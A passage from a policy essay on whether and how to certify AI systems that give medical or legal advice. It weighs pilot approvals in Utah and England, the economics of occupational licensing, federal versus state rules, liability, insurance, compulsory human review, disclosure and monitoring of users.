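| Nolla Health | Diagnosing acne and choosing among eight treatments | The proposal and its safeguards | Doctors: every case, then a sample |
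| Garfield AI | Recovering small debts | The firm's procedures | The client at each step, with solicitors accountable |
| Eudia Counsel | Legal work by a firm that uses AI | The firm's ownership and management | The firm's lawyers |

Utah's AI office and the SRA approved each AI service only for a task or a short list of tasks, as Bressman and colleagues and Bonardi and Branting propose. None of the authorities discussed here certified an AI system as competent in medicine or law, or made approval depend on a professional examination or a public benchmark. Utah's office comes closest to a pass mark with a rule it now describes as its normal practice, which requires a system to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians checking it before their supervision is relaxed.

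These cases support part of the third premise. An authority can permit a specific product to do a specific task and limit the permission to that task, at least when the company builds the product for it. Doctronic's renewal service can work from a fixed list of drugs, but a general chatbot has no such list. No authority has yet tried to limit a general chatbot's permission to one domain while the chatbot still answers questions about everything else.

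The cases provide much less evidence about whether the approach protects people. Companies volunteered for them and chose tasks that suited their systems, so good results would not show that AI is ready for harder work. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the same scrutiny it first received. Utah moved from refills to diagnosis in nine months, though it reviewed the acne system separately.

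The trials also lack a comparison with ordinary care. Doctors renew prescriptions in a hurry too, so 13 safety flags might be better or worse than their usual record. Utah could find out by having the same reviewers judge a mix of doctors' and AI renewals without knowing which were which. If, hypothetically, reviewers would object to 1% of doctors' renewals and 2% of the AI's, they would need about 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly four times as many as Doctronic's system completed in nine months.

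## Costs, access to advice and the alternatives

Testing an AI adviser takes money and expert time, and it delays products that might help people. The fourth premise is that the protection is worth the money, time and delay, compared with the alternatives. Economists have debated much the same question about human professions for decades.

### Lemons and licences

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how buyers' ignorance of quality can drive good sellers out of a market. Suppose a careful foreclosure adviser spends $350 worth of time on each client and gives advice worth $500, while a careless one spends $50 and gives advice worth $100. If half the advisers are careless and clients can't tell which, a consultation is worth $300 on average, so clients won't pay more than that. The careful advisers leave because they can't cover their costs, even though clients would have paid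 $400 for advice they knew was careful.

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that a minimum standard can make clients better off in such a market by keeping careless advisers out. It is most likely to help when clients care a lot about quality and good quality is cheap to provide. Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own standard tends to set it too high, because excluding competitors lets the remaining members charge more.

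In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman observed that the pressure to license an occupation usually comes from its members, not from customers they have harmed. He preferred certification in the strict sense because it leaves clients free to hire a cheaper, uncertified practitioner.

Much of the later evidence supports Friedman on prices. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that a routine check-up for a child cost 3% to 16% more in US states with stricter limits on nurse practitioners, with no sign of lower infant mortality, though infant mortality is a crude measure of the quality of a check-up. Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%. Customers valued licensed workers more, but only enough to offset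 about 80% of the higher prices.

The best evidence for licensing comes from midwives. Many US states and cities began to license them between 1900 and 1940, and Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimate that this reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. The results are compatible, because many midwives had little training at the time, whereas states today disagree mainly about occupations where there is less harm to prevent. Licensing seems to help most when the worst practitioners are dangerous and anyone can enter the occupation. This fairly describes AI advice, since anyone can call a freely available model a legal adviser.

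### Costs when the adviser is software

Licensing people raises prices mainly by limiting how many people do the work. One certified AI system could serve a whole country, so an examination need not create a shortage of advice. The main drawbacks would be the expense of the examination, the delay, and the loss of products that companies never build because they can't afford the test.

These costs are mostly fixed, which favours large developers. If one examination costs $2 million (an invented figure), a company with 50 million users pays 4 cents per user and a legal charity with 20,000 users pays $100. If each of the 50 states required its own examination at that price, the company would pay $2 per user and the charity $5,000. An authority could scale its fees to revenue, but a small developer would still have to collect the evidence.

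Akerlof's argument also needs some adjustment, because his buyers know how good the average seller is and so stay away, while many of the young investors in the FCA's survey assumed a protection that did not exist. People like them may use AI advice too much. Akerlof's logic still applies to investment in quality, since a company that pays lawyers to check its foreclosure answers can't easily charge for the checking if users don't notice the difference.

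A voluntary certificate might not solve that problem. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a website where people hire tradesmen, and found that customers responded to prices and reviews but hardly at all to whether the site had verified a tradesman's licence.

### Who would write the examinations

Bergman told Penn LDI that a federal office should set its benchmarks with help from specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programmes. These organisations know what good care looks like, but they also represent or depend on professionals whose work AI might replace.

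Some doctors would rule out an AI licence. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal to delegates of the American Medical Association, calls for model legislation to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, reports that nurses and physicians fear the Cicero Institute's bill would weaken protection for patients.

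AI companies have interests too. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. The institute's bill directs state insurance regulators to stop private insurers from refusing necessary services just because a licensed AI company delivers them. The bill's two-thirds rule for new restrictions also protects those companies' business.

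Leland's warning about self-interested standards therefore applies to both doctors and AI developers. Doctors might set the pass mark too high for any AI system, while large developers might prefer one they can meet and smaller rivals can't. An authority could have professionals write the questions but let people with no stake in either industry set the pass mark. It could also publish its evidence that the scores predict good advice, so outsiders could challenge a pass mark that mostly protected incomes.

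### A good professional or nobody

Whether weak AI advice does more good than harm depends on what help people would otherwise get. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The World Health Organization estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full coverage of essential health services in 2021.

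Suppose, again with invented numbers, that correct advice is worth 1 unit and wrong advice does 3 units of harm. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time provides 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 units per person on average, and a professional who is right 95% of the time provides 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. If a share s of the chatbot's users would otherwise have seen the professional and the rest would have had nobody, the chatbot's average effect is

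0.40 × (1 − s) − 0.40 × s = 0.40 × (1 − 2s).

The chatbot does good overall if fewer than half of its users would otherwise have seen a professional. Banning it would then do harm overall, even though the ban would protect that minority. Requiring the chatbot to match a professional would be the same mistake.

However, people without a professional usually have some other help. They search the internet or ask a relative, and in Bean and colleagues' trial, people who did this chose the right course of action about as often as those with a chatbot. If a search would give the homeowner 0.40 units of benefit, the chatbot adds nothing. Certifiers should therefore compare AI advice with what people in her position would otherwise do.

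A lower pass mark for people without access to professionals would also mean that poorer people get less reliable advice. The Cicero Institute's bill comes close to this. It would lift the state's limits on provisional services for consenting patients who live in an area short of health professionals or can't see a suitable clinician in time. These patients would need a physician's referral or attestation, which could be hard to get for people who lack access to a physician.

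### One federal office, fifty states or private bodies

Companies that make AI agents for health care are lobbying federal officials for a national licence, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. They argue that state-by-state approval slows innovation. A national licence would save small developers from paying for fifty examinations. Friedman would have been suspicious of the lobbying, but it doesn't show that a national licence is a bad idea.

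States are writing their own rules. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counts more than 280 state bills on health AI in 2026, of which 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. The 2025 figures were similar, with more than 250 bills and 33 laws in 21 states by mid-October, according to Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025). Most of the 2026 laws that Manatt Health describes cover chatbots' disclosures and safeguards, insurers' use of AI, or its use in therapy, and do not require AI to pass an examination in medical advice.

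Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. He warns that with 50 sets of state rules, companies may decide that smaller states are "not worth it" (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). People in those states may already have the fewest doctors and lawyers.

Bergman proposes that Congress create one office inside the federal health department. States would have to accept its certificates but would keep control of scope of practice, supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. Pearson's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* attributes a less centralised version to Julia Hinkley of Penn LDI. It would leave testing before sale to the FDA and continuing oversight to state medical boards, under a new federal licensing board. The state boards could act on local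 complaints, but they would need prompt access to the developer's data.

A federal standard could also weaken state rules. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* contrasts a Senate proposal that would set a floor, letting states add protections, with the December 2025 order in which the president seeks something closer to a ceiling on what states can require. Bergman points out that only Congress can override state law, and accepts that it should do so only if it provides a real standard in return.

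States could instead recognise one another's licences. The Cicero bill would require a state to do so unless the other state's rules were materially less protective or the company wanted a wider scope. A company licensed this way could skip the provisional period. Mutual recognition would avoid repeated tests, but it would also encourage companies to apply first wherever approval was easiest.

The best arrangement probably differs between domains. Ibuprofen affects blood pressure the same way in Ohio and Utah, so one national test of that knowledge makes sense. Foreclosure procedure differs between the two states, so even a national examiner would need to test it separately for each.

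Private bodies could do the testing under either arrangement. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five "independent verification organizations" that would assess AI models. But if developers choose and pay the organisation that tests them, they may pick a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose their own auditor. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. A certifier of AI systems could adopt most of these measures.

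### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability law lets injured people sue, so nobody has to define a domain or write an examination in advance. In theory, this leaves the decision about how much to test to the developer, which knows the product best and pays damages if it tests too little.

Few victims of negligence sue. A study of New York hospitals in the 1980s found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a claim. A developer that compensated only 2% of its victims, each in full, would pay for only a fiftieth of the harm. People who get bad advice from a chatbot may be even less likely to sue, since many never learn that the advice was bad.

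It is also unclear who should pay for AI mistakes. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final decisions to doctors. The AMA now wants laws that protect physicians who used an AI product as intended and that hold hospitals or vendors responsible when they required its use. This seems fair where a doctor could not have checked the software's information, but a broader shield would remove one of the doctor's reasons to check it.

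The AMA's own liability brief has a more precise rule. As Nonalgorithmic summarises it, each party's responsibility depends on its authority, the information it had and its ability to prevent the harm. Under that rule, the company bears most of the responsibility for the homeowner's chatbot, because no professional saw the answer. By the end of July 2026, states had introduced about 20 AI liability bills that year and passed none, according to Manatt Health. One California bill would stop AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software.

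Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that a small company could pay claims. The AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate cover, and the Cicero bill would require it of licensed services. Insurers also have a reason to inspect products and charge careless developers more. But they rely on risks that are mostly independent of one another. If 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of a costly mistake in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims. If 1,000 clinics use one model with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the insurer can expect no claims in most years and perhaps 1,000 in a bad one. Insurers may respond by setting low limits on cover, which would leave some victims without compensation in a bad year.

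### Requiring a human to check

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1717* (2026), as introduced, would require a licensed clinician to approve any AI output that contributes materially to a diagnosis or treatment plan.

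Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA in August 2026 that such review may soon harm patients. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, adding AI improved results when humans alone did better than AI alone, but adding humans worsened them when the AI was better. The essay attributes the worse results to doctors' tendency to distrust algorithms and the loss of skill that comes from relying on them.

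For example, suppose an AI system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of its 50 errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. She fixes 25 cases and spoils about 10, so the number of correct answers rises to about 965. If the system improves to 990 and she catches errors and overrules correct answers at the same rates, she fixes 5 cases and still spoils about 10, so her review lowers the total to about 985.

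However, the calculation treats all errors as equal. If the five errors she corrects include a fatal dose and the ten she introduces are minor, her review is still worth having. Most of the essay's evidence also comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. Two authors have financial interests in the answer, since Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

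In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that doing better on a clinical task does not always help patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as an aid, so it does not refute the claim about AI working alone. It is still a good reason to measure patient outcomes before removing doctors.

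According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet* also argues that time pressure and excessive trust in software often reduce review to cursory approval. The legal scholar Nicholson Price notes in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) that small hospitals often lack the staff to test AI systems, so the work falls on individual clinicians. If review were compulsory, people who have no professional to ask would lose the advice.

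### Titles, disclosure and expert developers

Banning AI systems from claiming a professional title has few drawbacks and is hard to object to. Six of the state chatbot laws passed in 2026 forbid chatbots from posing as mental health providers, though bills covering all licensed health professions had not passed by the end of July. These bans are much narrower than the bans on AI therapy itself, and they don't prevent bad advice, since a chatbot that never calls itself a lawyer can still give the homeowner the wrong deadline.

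Most of the new chatbot laws also require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which the homeowner already knows. It would help her more to know how often the system gets foreclosure deadlines wrong, but someone would have to measure that first. Useful disclosure therefore requires most of the same testing as certification, though it doesn't require a pass mark.

New York State Assembly bill *A. 9219* (2025) would regulate how developers build AI meant for use in a regulated profession. A developer would have to show that at least one licensed or certified expert with three years' experience took a substantial part in the system's design, choice of data, testing and later evaluation. The state attorney general would issue a certificate of compliance and could seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, but users could not sue under the act.

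Expert involvement probably prevents some elementary mistakes, and checking it costs little. But the certificate would show only that an expert took part, and a user could easily read it as proof that the advice is good. One lawyer also can't know every field of law. The bill's reach is uncertain too. It lists legal documents among the uses it covers, but applies to professions regulated under a part of New York's education law that does not govern lawyers. It might also not cover a general chatbot if its maker said it was not intended for professional use.

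### Watching what happens to users

The company or an authority could catch errors too rare for an examination to find by following a sample of users, recording what happened to them and comparing them with similar people who got advice elsewhere. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, while the device makers' trade group opposes extra monitoring that takes no account of a product's actual risk.

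Court records make foreclosure advice easier to monitor, because they show whether a homeowner replied in time and whether she lost the house. But a researcher would need her consent to link those records to her conversations. Homeowners who consent may differ from those who refuse, and those who lose their homes may be hard to find afterwards. Monitoring also protects only later users, so it suits advice about small sums better than advice about chest pain.

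### What can go with certification

Several of these measures would make a certificate more useful. A ban on false titles could also cover false certificates. Experts of the kind the New York bill requires could help write the test cases, and a certifier could publish each system's error rate along with its pass. Insurers could charge certified systems less if their own claims data showed that those systems did less harm. Monitoring could check the certifier as well as the developer by showing whether systems with higher scores led to better results.

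Human review is harder to fit into certification, because a rule that a professional must approve every answer makes a certificate for independent advice pointless. A certifier could instead require review only where testing had shown that it improved results. AMIA, a professional association for health informatics, distinguishes between reviewing an answer at the point of care and having people oversee deployment or later updates. A company could keep human control of updates even if doctors did not read each reply.

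Liability is the hardest alternative to combine with certification. Developers will want passing the examination to protect them from lawsuits, and some protection may be needed to persuade the makers of general chatbots to apply. But full immunity would leave nobody to pay for the mistakes the examination missed. As a compromise, a current certificate could protect a company from punitive damages, which courts award to punish misconduct, but the company would still have to compensate the homeowner for her actual loss. It would lose that protection if it had hidden a known error or changed the system without telling the certifier.
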